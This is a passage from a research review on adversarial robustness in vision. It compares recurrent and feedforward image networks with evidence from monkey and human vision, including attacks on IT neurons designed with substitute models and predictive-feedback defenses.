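A better test would use attacks weak enough that the networks still classify most pictures correctly, and networks whose clean accuracy barely changes when the bottlenecks are added. Stevinson and colleagues already have suitable networks. Adding the same bottlenecks to a ResNet-50 lowered its clean accuracy only from 97.2% to 94.5%, but they did not report its accuracy on corrupted or attacked pictures.

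### Why noise may be a special case

Adversarial failures can share a cause with failures under noise without sharing it with failures under other degradations. In the small superposition network, the boundary between any two classes is flat, so interference that brings the boundary closer to an input makes that input both easier to attack and more likely to be misclassified under Gaussian noise. Anything else that moves a nearly flat boundary closer, such as a fragile feature or a gap in the training data, has the same effect.

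Reduced contrast is different because it moves a picture in a single direction, towards plain grey. Halving the contrast of a CIFAR-10 picture whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it a distance of 5.54, about as far as adding noise at σ = 0.1 typically does. But the noise spreads that distance over many directions, and usually moves the picture only about 0.1 in any given one.

Now suppose the nearest boundary is 2 away, in the direction of grey. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot reach it, and the noise almost never will, but halving the contrast easily crosses it. Training could also move a boundary further away in the directions attackers use but closer in the direction of grey. Adversarial training may do something like this when it improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on low-contrast ones.

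Even failures on noise and blur may not always share a cause. Both mainly affect high frequencies, and a low-pass filter helps with both. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* found that training on blur didn't help with noise. The training barely changed how similar the network's features were for clean and blurred pictures, so the network seems to have adapted to blur without removing a more general weakness.

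The bottleneck networks' CIFAR-10-C scores are averages over 15 corruptions. Separating the scores by corruption could test whether interference matters for noise in particular. If interference causes failures under both adversarial attack and noise, but not under other corruptions, a network with a tighter bottleneck should lose a larger share of its clean accuracy in Gaussian noise than in fog.

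## What does recurrence in the primate brain do for degraded images?

Almost all the networks described so far are feedforward, meaning that signals travel only from the picture to the label. The primate visual system also sends signals sideways and backwards. Its main route for recognising objects, the ventral stream, runs through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where the combined activity of many neurons reveals which object is in view. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection along this route has at least one counterpart that is not feedforward.

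These other connections come in two kinds, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward*. Lateral connections carry an area's output back into the same area, and feedback connections carry it to an earlier area. A network with either kind is recurrent, and its response to a still picture can change over time.

Researchers therefore look for signs of recurrence in the timing of brain activity. IT neurons start responding less than 100 milliseconds (ms) after a picture appears. If researchers can't identify the object from this activity until later, the brain may have needed the extra time for recurrent processing.

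### Thirty extra milliseconds

*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) looked for this delay. The researchers showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to two monkeys and 88 people. Many of the pictures had cluttered backgrounds, occluders or missing parts. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and the viewer then chose between two objects. The researchers picked out 266 "challenge" pictures, on which the monkeys did much better than the feedforward network AlexNet, and 149 "control" pictures, on which both did well.

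They also recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10 ms of activity, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object, then noted when the classifier first matched the monkeys' accuracy on each picture. The median time was 115 ms for control pictures and 145 ms for challenge pictures.

IT neurons began responding to both sets at practically the same time, and so did neurons in V4, the area before IT, so the extra 30 ms did not come from a late start. When the researchers equalised basic image properties such as brightness and spatial frequency, a delay of about 24 ms remained. They also found a delay when the monkeys only looked at the pictures, and in two other monkeys that had never trained on the task.

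Signals take roughly 10 to 15 ms to pass from one stage of the ventral stream to the next, so 30 ms allows for at least two more stages of processing. Kar and colleagues could not tell whether the signals were looping through earlier areas, coming back from the frontal lobe or circulating within IT itself.

Late activity is also only correlational evidence for recurrence, because a weak feedforward signal might start on time but take longer to become readable. Overall firing around 150 ms was 17% higher for challenge pictures than for controls, which counts against a generally weak response, but the part of the response that identifies the object could still have been weak.

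*Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* interprets the late activity as a mismatch between what one stage predicts and what another receives. So even if the activity does depend on feedback, it may not be a cleaned-up version of the picture.

The delay was also only loosely related to visible degradation. The presence of an occluder and the object's size and position predicted a later solution, but only very weakly. The gap between the monkeys' performance and AlexNet's predicted it much better, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Recurrence therefore seems to help with many kinds of difficult picture, not only occluded ones.

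### Recognising a tenth of an object

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) studied how people recognize objects with parts missing. They showed 21 people small, randomly chosen parts of objects from five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with 10% visible.

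On some trials, a high-contrast noise pattern immediately replaced the picture, a technique called backward masking. The usual theory is that the mask arrives after the first feedforward signals have passed through, so it mainly disrupts recurrent processing. Masking impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but it made partly visible objects much harder to recognise at exposures of up to 100 ms.

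Tang and colleagues compared these results with earlier recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. Responses to partly visible objects came about 50 ms later than responses to whole ones. Masking also tended to impair recognition more for pictures that produced later responses, with a correlation of 0.37. This figure comes from only two electrodes, and the recordings and the masking test involved different people.

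In other experiments, too, masking did more harm when recognition was difficult. Kar and colleagues found that, with masking, monkeys did worse on challenge pictures than on control pictures at short exposures, but equally well when they saw each picture for 267 ms. Rajaei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured the magnetic fields produced by people's brain activity. Masking made the object harder to decode from signals between 185 and 237 ms, and harder for people to recognise, but only when the object was partly covered.

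Masking is an intervention, unlike recording, so it shows that interrupting the processing of a picture causes errors, but not that the interrupted processing was recurrent. The mask also sends feedforward signals through the same neurons, and these can mix with the response to the picture or cut it short. Masking would also reduce accuracy more on difficult pictures than on easy ones if difficult pictures needed more time to build up a readable feedforward signal.

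Feedforward and recurrent processing also overlap in time. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte et al., 2014) reports that feedback from one visual area can affect the visual area immediately below it within as little as 10 ms. Even a very early response may therefore include some recurrence.

The same uncertainty applies to newer masking studies. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used masking to separate recurrent from feedforward activity in people and concluded that recurrence changes how the brain represents pictures, but that conclusion depends on how cleanly a mask separates the two kinds of activity.

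### Silencing part of the frontal lobe

A more direct test is to keep the image unchanged and silence a brain area that might be sending signals back. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to temporarily silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC), a region of the frontal lobe, while monkeys identified objects. They recorded from IT cortex at the same time.

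Silencing these parts made the object harder to identify from IT activity more than 150 ms after the picture appeared. The monkeys also made more mistakes, especially on pictures where the object normally becomes identifiable from IT activity late. These results are the strongest evidence that primates need signals from outside the feedforward route to recognise difficult pictures. Because IT activity changed too, silencing vlPFC cannot have affected only the monkeys' final choice.

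The experiment doesn't show what the signals from vlPFC contain, because silencing the area would remove them whatever they carry. They might carry a guess about the object based on the first response in IT, or they might be a general boost, similar to attention, that matters most when the evidence in IT is weak. In a later conference abstract, Wehrheim and Kar write that researchers still lack a computational account of what vlPFC does in object recognition.

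A recent mouse study, *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, examined illusory contours, which are edges an animal perceives where none are drawn. The researchers identified individual neurons in V1 that respond to these contours, then activated them with light while the mouse was shown no image. The surrounding neurons produced the pattern of activity that normally represents the contour. This shows that activity in a few neurons can cause a local circuit to fill in the rest of a pattern. The experiment did not test whether filling in helps an animal recognise a damaged or partly hidden object.

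The pictures in these experiments on monkeys, people and mice were difficult because of their content, random missing parts or short exposure. None had small changes optimised to fool the viewer. The evidence therefore concerns average-case robustness and does not show whether primates also resist worst-case changes.

### Recurrent networks on damaged digits

Researchers can add or remove connections in an artificial network much more precisely than in a brain. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) did this in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* with small networks that recognise digits. The tasks were to identify a digit covered by fragments of other digits, name every digit in an overlapping group, and recognise handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise.

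They started with a feedforward network with two hidden layers, then added lateral connections, feedback connections or both. Extra connections mean extra weights, which could improve accuracy by themselves. For comparison, the researchers therefore built two larger feedforward networks, one with more features per layer and one with larger filters, which take in a wider area of the picture. The table gives error rates:

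| | Feedforward, more features | Feedforward, larger filters | Lateral | Lateral and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 38,272 | 26,816 | 28,416 | 37,568 |
| Light debris | 4.23% | 1.73% | 0.77% | 0.80% |
| Heavy debris | 68.49% | 29.58% | 11.13% | 9.32% |
| Three overlapping digits | 6.30% | 3.74% | 2.45% | 1.85% |
| Five overlapping digits | 16.50% | 13.97% | 12.31% | 11.50% |
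| Handwritten digits, no noise | 2.42% | 1.43% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Handwritten digits, strong noise | 35.15% | 17.44% | 11.51% | 8.85% |

Each recurrent network does better on every task than its feedforward counterpart, which has a similar number of weights. The advantage is largest for heavy debris and much smaller for five overlapping digits. Going from three digits to five raised the error rates of both the network with larger filters and the fully recurrent network by about ten percentage points.

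Recurrence helped a lot with noisy images. Spoerer and colleagues had expected it to make no particular difference there, because the best linear filter for detecting a simple feature is still the best when independent Gaussian noise is added to the image. The benefit of recurrence is therefore not limited to working out which object is in front of which.

The feedforward networks processed each picture once, while the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. With feedback, a signal could pass through up to eight layers before the final answer, compared with two in the feedforward networks. The recurrent networks also did far more arithmetic per picture. The experiment therefore shows that reusing weights several times is better than using a similar number of weights once, but it does not show that a deeper feedforward network would have done worse.

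Recurrence also lets each unit draw on a larger area of the picture, through its neighbours. This may be part of the benefit, since the feedforward network with larger filters did much better than the one with more features, despite having fewer weights. After training on heavy debris, that network got only 0.34% of uncovered digits wrong, compared with 0.55% for the fully recurrent network, so it had clearly learned the digits and its difficulty was with the debris.

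The networks had trained on debris and overlapping digits like those in the tests, so these error rates, unlike ImageNet-C scores, don't measure robustness to unfamiliar damage.

### More realistic occlusion

Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019) used almost the same set of networks in *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*. They placed the target digit behind two to four others in a simulated three-dimensional scene. With three occluders and a separate view for each eye, the basic feedforward network had an error rate of 26.7%. The two larger feedforward networks did no better, at 27.9% and 28.7%, but the network with lateral and feedback connections reached 18.9%. Extra weights therefore can't explain the improvement, but extra depth could, because the recurrent networks again ran for four time steps.

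Over the recurrent networks' four steps, activity in the last hidden layer moved closer to what the uncovered target would produce, relative to what the occluders would produce. The recurrent weights added up to a slightly negative number, which suggests that they partly suppress the response to the occluders. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* develops a related idea. Explaining away means that once a network has identified the object in front, it can attribute part of the picture to that object and stop treating that part as evidence about the object behind.

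The benefit was smaller for more complicated objects. In *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019), the same researchers used 79 household items, photographed in a simulator against a natural background. With a single view and 80% of the target hidden, the error rate was 51.7% for the best feedforward network and 50.2% for the fully recurrent one. With two views and all levels of occlusion combined, the network with feedback but no lateral connections had a slightly higher error rate than the best feedforward network (7.0% compared with 6.7%).

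### Pulling a picture towards a memory

Tang and colleagues built a different kind of recurrent network, based on attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that stays the same once the network reaches it, and that draws in similar patterns. They took a late layer of AlexNet, in which 4,096 numbers describe the picture, and connected every unit in it to every other. The network then updated those numbers repeatedly:

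h_next = f(W · h)

Here h is the list of numbers, W holds the new recurrent weights and f keeps the values within fixed limits. The researchers chose W so that the h for each whole object was an attractor. A partly visible object starts with a different h, and each update should move it closer to that of a whole object.

This network got 57% of the partly visible objects right, significantly better than AlexNet alone. It also reproduced the effect of masking. Its accuracy was 37% when a mask replaced the picture after two steps, and 58% when the mask appeared after 256 steps.

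The comparison with AlexNet was less closely matched than those between the digit networks. The connections in W add about 16.8 million weights, and the recurrent network can update many times. W also stores the whole objects, so the recurrent network had a memory as well as loops. Further training on the same whole objects did not improve AlexNet's performance at low visibility, which suggests that training on them was not enough. But Tang and colleagues did not test a feedforward network with an equally large memory.

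Attractors don't help with every kind of damage either. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components* (2022) tested a similar idea on handwritten digits with nine kinds of distortion. The attractor network was more accurate on average at all but the lowest level of distortion. But its feedforward part alone did better on three of the nine kinds, including deletion, even though attractors are supposed to be good at restoring missing parts.

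### More layers can do the same work

The main alternative to recurrence is depth. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward one by making a separate copy of its layers for each step. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call this unrolling. The unrolled network gives the same answers but is much deeper and contains many copies of the same weights.

Kar and colleagues found signs that depth can partly replace recurrence. AlexNet, with eight layers, explained 44% of the explainable variation in the earliest IT responses but less than 20% in the later ones. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers explained 5.8 percentage points more of the late responses than the shallower ones. CORnet, a shallow recurrent network, also explained the late responses better. The deeper networks failed on fewer of the pictures that monkeys could recognise, and the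 pictures they still failed on took IT even longer to solve.

The decline in AlexNet's fit could reflect harder pictures as well as a change in how the brain processes them. The later measurements included only pictures that IT had not yet solved, and AlexNet fails on many of them.

The vision transformers described earlier are feedforward but still recognised many pictures with half of the tiles missing, so a machine can recognise partly visible objects without recurrence.

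Whether recurrent networks outperform feedforward networks depends on what researchers hold equal. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) found that recurrent networks did better on natural images than feedforward networks with the same number of weights. But when van Bergen and Kriegeskorte compared the networks using the same amount of computation, their accuracy was about the same.

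No comparison of recurrent and feedforward networks can hold everything equal, because a feedforward network with the same depth and the same repeated weights would be the recurrent network unrolled. The practical advantages of recurrence are fewer separate weights and a variable number of steps. The 2020 network stopped once its confidence was high enough, so it took fewer steps on easy pictures than on hard ones.

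## Are human and monkey vision robust to worst-case perturbations?

A fair test of whether the brain resists adversarial attacks needs an attack designed for the brain. Many researchers have assumed that the brain resists both attacks and natural image degradation, because the changes that fool networks usually look like faint noise to people. This is weak evidence, since an attack designed for one network can also fail on another.

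A true white-box attack on the brain is impossible because nobody has its weights or gradients. Researchers instead train a network to respond as the brain does, attack this substitute, and show the resulting pictures to an animal or a person. If the response changes, the brain is sensitive to that perturbation. If it doesn't, the brain may be robust, or the attack on the substitute may have produced the wrong perturbation. These experiments can therefore show that vision is fragile but not that it is robust.

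### Attacking neurons in IT cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked 21 recording sites in the IT cortex of a monkey. They measured how far an attack with an l2 budget of ε could move a site's response:

s(ε) = (1/σ) × average over pictures x of [ max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ]

Here r is the site's response, δ is any change of length ε or less, and σ is the standard deviation of the response over many clean pictures. A value of 1 means the attack typically moves the response by σ.

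The substitute was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added output for each site. Each day the researchers did the following:

1. They ran PGD on the substitute to find the change to each picture that should raise or lower a site's response the most.
2. They showed the monkey the clean and altered pictures for 100 ms each, and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 ms after each picture appeared.
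3. They retrained the substitute on the new recordings, then started again with new pictures.

After six days, the substitute had learned from about 100,000 recordings. At ε = 1, the attacks moved the neurons' responses 2.7 times as far on the last day as on the second.

Neurons respond slightly differently each time the same picture is shown, so even an attack with no effect would seem to change their response. To avoid counting this noise as sensitivity, Guo and colleagues subtracted any change in the opposite direction to the one the substitute model predicted.

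The tested budgets ranged from 1 to 10 in l2 length. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an l2 length of up to 6.1, and turning one black pixel white produces a perturbation of length 1.73. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the end of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks.

This comparison favours the brain because the attacks on the networks used their real gradients and the best of 100 random starts, while the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect substitute. Better attacks could only make the IT sites look more sensitive. The main weakness is that the sample is small and comes from one animal, and each site picks up several neurons at once.

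The attacks could also reverse a site's category preferences. With an average budget of 4.0, an altered picture from a category that normally produced a weak response produced as strong a response as pictures from the site's preferred category. At a budget of 10, the average response to altered pictures was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred categories.

Gaussian noise of the same length had a much smaller effect. This is the √n effect that Fawzi and colleagues described for classifiers. A neuron can therefore seem stable in every noise test and still be easy to attack.

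### From fragile neurons to fragile perception

Small perturbations that change neurons' responses don't necessarily change behaviour. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures, one after the other, and asked whether they were identical. When the pictures differed only by an attack of length 1, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same attacks measurably changed the responses of monkey neurons.

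Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations. Perception may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons. If a later area averages the responses of 1,000 neurons, changing one response by σ changes the average by only a thousandth of σ. But averaging protects only against attacks on single neurons. An attacker targeting the average would look for a change that shifted many responses in the same direction.

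Later work shows that an attack can control several sites at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys. They fitted a robust network to the sites' responses to at least 10,000 pictures, then used it overnight to alter 50 new pictures. They aimed to push the sites' activity into a chosen pattern, such as raising activity at one site without changing it at the others.

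Activity moved in the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, 2.6 times the size of the unwanted changes in other directions. In one demonstration, eleven sets of altered pictures changed the average activity of six sites so that a plot of the results spelled "MIT". The substitute was still an imperfect copy, because it predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed.

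Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and did not test what the monkeys or people saw. They suggest that many patterns of IT activity may produce the same percept. If so, an attack could change IT activity greatly without changing what an animal sees. But IT contains roughly ten million neurons, so control over ten sites doesn't show how much an attack could change the activity of the whole population, or whether the animal would then misidentify the object.

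### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested behaviour directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They attacked versions of ResNet-50 that had received different amounts of adversarial training, then showed people the altered pictures for 200 ms each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

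Attacks on the standard network had almost no effect on people, even at an l2 length of 30. But attacks of the same length on a network trained with a budget of 3 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the researchers chose the new category in advance, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

People were more robust to these attacks than a second robust network that was not used to design them. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to make errors at the same rate as the network. However, an attack designed with the brain's gradients might reduce or reverse this advantage.

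A change of length 30 is large for machine learning, though it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures (about 130). Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of this length do not stop people from recognising objects. Like networks, people can therefore tolerate random changes of a given length and still fail when an adversary chooses a change of the same length.

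It is less clear that these failures are mistakes. People's judgments normally decide what a picture shows, so if a change makes most people see a cat, the picture may now show a cat. Guo and colleagues point out that with an l2 budget above 20, an attacker could fool people by pasting in another object. A budget of 30 would be just enough for the 32-pixel occluder described earlier. Blending in part of a picture from the target category didn't work within a budget of 30, so the robust networks produced changes that were more efficient than blending. But the experiment is better evidence that small changes can control what people see than that they can make people wrong.

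Much smaller changes also influence people, but only slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the changes pushed networks towards "cat" on one copy and "truck" on the other. People chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

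People's choices matched the attack 52% of the time with a budget of 2/255, half the usual one for ImageNet. The choices of a network not used to design the attack matched it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was reliable across several hundred participants and grew with the size of the change. People's answers depended on the question they were asked, so they can't have been choosing whichever copy looked more distorted.

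However, both copies in this test show the same object, so the object itself gives people no reason to choose one over the other. When people classified a single picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. The attack biased their perception but did not usually change the category they saw, so most of these pictures would not count as adversarial examples for people.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can predict the labels that networks confidently give to strange-looking images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features, and reports that it fell close to chance with better controls. Neither result provides much evidence about robustness, because guessing a network's label is a different task from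 being fooled by an image.

### Does the noise argument apply to people?

Veerabadran and colleagues note that Ford and colleagues' argument should apply to people as well as machines. People make some errors on noisy images, so if their decision boundaries are nearly flat, there should be adversarial examples close to the images they classify correctly.

If a person mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.3, the half-space formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.70, which is less than the distance produced by changing one pixel from black to white. No experiment has found a change this small that makes people name the wrong object.

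The substitutes may not be good enough to find it, or human decision boundaries may be too curved for the formula. People also give different answers to the same picture at different times. If the 1% comes from lapses of attention, there may be no fixed region of errors for an attacker to reach. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had to correct for such lapses, which they measured by occasionally asking people to identify a plain blue circle or triangle. Without a similar correction, a person's error rate in noise cannot be used in the formula.

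### How a poor substitute hides a weakness

The 2023 experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading. If the researchers had used only the standard network, they would have concluded that people resist changes of length 30. Using the robust network, they concluded the opposite about the same kind of pictures.

The same thing happens with neurons. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one to recordings from face-selective parts of IT cortex. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to make series of pictures that should raise or lower a recording site's response in steps. In one monkey, the average correlation between the intended and measured responses was 0.86 for the robust model and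 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can predict a neuron well and still be a poor guide to attacking it. Predicting responses to natural pictures tests some of the model's weights much more thoroughly than others. Fine patterns vary little in these pictures, so a model can give them far too much weight without making many bad predictions.

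For example, suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, whose strength has a standard deviation of 1 across natural pictures, and not to a fine pattern, whose strength has a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct weights are (1, 0), but a fitted model has (1, 5). The model predicts responses to natural pictures very well, because the mistaken weight adds errors of only about 0.05. But an attack on the model changes mostly the fine pattern. The model predicts that an attack of length 1 will raise the response by 5.1, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.2. Changing the coarse pattern alone by the same amount would have raised it by 1. Someone who relied on the model to find the worst-case change would conclude that the neuron was about five times as robust as it is.

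*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found similar differences among models fitted to human brain scans. Fourteen standard networks were about equally good at predicting activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, but small attacks changed their predictions drastically. An attack on one standard model usually had little effect on the others. Attacks on robust models needed larger changes, but they transferred better and altered recognisable features. For instance, attacks aimed at the face area made parts of a picture look more or less like a face.

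McNeal and Ratan Murty think the standard models' fragility is a way they differ from the brain. This is plausible, since monkey IT sites were much less sensitive than a standard network's units. But McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked only models and did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so their results do not show how stable the human areas are.

Robust networks are better substitutes for human vision than standard ones, but they are still far from exact copies. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that on pictures designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices only about as often as expected by chance. Attacks made using today's robust networks may therefore miss weaknesses that a better substitute would expose.

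### What viewing time reveals

If recurrence protects the brain from attack, attacks should work better when people have too little time for recurrence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 ms each, followed by a series of high-contrast masks. Each person chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

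The researchers generated the attacks using ten feedforward networks, each with an added layer that blurred the picture towards its edges as the eye does. They limited the size of each attack to 32/255, eight times the usual limit. For comparison, they also turned each attack upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size but spoiled its match with the picture. These upside-down attacks changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

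People made more errors with the real attack than with the upside-down one. Some people were tested on more than one pair of categories, giving 91 comparisons, and accuracy was lower with the real attack in 61 of them. When neither option was correct, the attack also influenced which one people chose, so it did more than make the picture harder to see.

With unlimited time, people could generally still name the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that lateral and feedback connections may make people more robust. Alternatively, they suggest that people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to different attacks that we can't find using feedforward networks.

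Later evidence makes the effect of time look smaller. Veerabadran and colleagues describe what seems to be the same brief-viewing experiment and estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. When different participants had unlimited time to view cat and dog images, the attack still raised the error rate by 4.6 points, from 8.9% with the control to 13.5%. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that such large changes may simply hide useful parts of the picture.

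Even a much stronger effect under brief viewing would not show that recurrence removes the attack. Suppose that a person's evidence for the right answer varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and the person makes an error whenever it falls below zero. If the average is 1 after a brief look, the error rate is 16%, and an attack that lowers the average by 0.3 raises it to 24%. If a longer look raises the average to 3, the same attack raises the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The attack lowers the average by the same amount in both cases, but after the longer look the average starts further above zero. The extra evidence could come from recurrence, from a feedforward signal that builds up over time, or from looking at different parts of the picture. Eye movements might also weaken the attack itself, since the blurring layer models an eye that stays on the centre.

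Gaziv and colleagues found that varying viewing time between 100 and 800 ms made little difference to how well attacks generated with robust networks worked on people. This suggests that extra viewing time alone doesn't protect people from every attack. But the experiment used no masks, so recurrent processing could continue after even the shortest presentation, and the results cannot show how well the attacks would work without that processing.

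Recordings could separate early from late effects more directly. Guo and colleagues counted spikes from 70 to 170 ms together, which combines the early responses in IT with later ones that may depend on recurrence. Counting them separately would show whether an attack's effect shrinks as processing continues. If it did, researchers would still need to repeat the test with a substitute fitted to the late responses, since the effect might have shrunk only because the attack was designed for the early ones.

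## What can the biology of recurrence establish about machine defenses?

The brain has feedback connections that most image classifiers lack, and people cope with noisy pictures better than those classifiers do. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, took this as a reason to add feedback to ordinary networks, hoping to make them more robust to both corruptions and attacks. For this reasoning to lead to a working defense, four things have to be true:

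1. Recurrence helps primates recognise degraded images.
2. An artificial recurrent network does the computation that helps the primates.
3. The benefit extends to perturbations that an attacker has chosen.
4. The benefit survives an attack designed for that particular network.

There is good evidence that recurrence helps primates, since monkeys make more mistakes on difficult pictures when researchers silence part of the frontal lobe. It is much less clear whether any artificial network does the same computation, because nobody knows what information the signals from the frontal lobe carry. A few recurrent networks have resisted adversarial perturbations slightly better than their feedforward versions. None of the studies below shows that such a gain survives a thorough adaptive attack, and in one of them the gain vanished once the attack accounted for the recurrence.

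The brain may be no better a model to copy than adversarially trained networks, since the monkey IT sites that Guo and colleagues attacked were slightly more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than comparable units in those networks.

Brains may also have loops for reasons unrelated to robustness. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that reusing the same neurons saves space, wiring and energy. They think recurrence also makes vision more robust, but these savings alone might explain why recurrence evolved.

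### Loops and layers

Unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one doesn't change its answers, so the two versions have the same error set and are equally robust. If a recurrent network resists attack, loops therefore can't be the only way to get that resistance. It might come from the extra depth, the extra computation or the way the network was trained.

Ordinary networks may already do something similar to recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe work by Liao and Poggio, who showed that a ResNet becomes equivalent to a recurrent network if some of its layers share weights. ResNets trained with this restriction did about as well on standard tests as unrestricted ones. But ordinary ResNets are very easy to attack, so this kind of computation is not enough to make a network robust.

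Differences in training can also make recurrence look more useful than it is. Choksi and colleagues re-examined an earlier recurrent network that had scored more than 70% on clean pictures, compared with about 60% for its feedforward version. They raised the feedforward network's accuracy to 70% by adjusting its learning rate. Adding normalisation layers brought it to 72%, which matched the recurrent network.

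Unrolling also shows how to attack a recurrent network. The image affects the final answer through every step, so a white-box attacker should backpropagate through all of them. Omitting some steps can produce a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

Suppose a network uses two pixel values, a and b, to compute a feedback signal f = 2a − b. It then computes the score for the right class as a − f. An attacker who treats f as a constant will lower a by 0.1, expecting the score to fall by 0.1. But a − f equals b − a, so the score rises by 0.1. The attack fails, although raising a by 0.1 would have worked.

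### Predictive feedback

Choksi and colleagues based their feedback on predictive coding, a theory in which each stage of the brain predicts the activity of the stage below and uses its errors to correct itself. They froze the weights of two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They then used only clean images to train feedback connections that reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above.

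The network first processes a picture in the usual way. After that, it repeatedly updates each layer's activity, e:

e_next = β · (signal from below) + λ · (prediction from above) + (1 − β − λ) · e − α · (error gradient)

The last term changes e so that it better predicts the layer below. In the first experiments, β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01, so the feedback contributed only a little at each step.

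The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise. The noise levels probably refer to rescaled pixel values, so they aren't comparable with the values of σ used elsewhere.

| Noise level | VGG16, first pass | VGG16, after 15 steps | EfficientNetB0, first pass | EfficientNetB0, after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
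| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Feedback helped in strong noise, but it slightly lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean and mildly noisy pictures. It reduced errors on the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the average error over all 19 corruptions that Choksi and colleagues used fell only after they tuned the coefficients on pictures with Gaussian noise.

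Feedback seems to work partly by moving the representation of a noisy picture back towards that of the clean one. At the highest noise level in the table, the error in the reconstructed picture fell by about 6% for VGG16 but by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0, although EfficientNetB0 gained much more accuracy. Cleaning up the pixels therefore can't explain most of EfficientNetB0's gain. Its internal features also moved closer to those for the clean picture, which may matter more.

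For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 pictures that each network classified correctly at every step. They used PGD with an l2 budget and a similar iterative attack with an l-infinity budget. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 on 100 pictures with HopSkipJump, which uses only the labels a model returns. They compared the networks near the attack sizes at which the success rate changed fastest, rather than at one standard budget.

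On average, feedback made the attacks succeed less often, but at a few attack sizes they succeeded more often. The improvement was small, and Choksi and colleagues describe both networks as far less robust than the best defenses. They don't say whether the gradients passed through all the time steps, so the gradient-based attacks may not have been as strong as possible. HopSkipJump doesn't use the network's gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain its result, but that test used only 100 pictures and one network.

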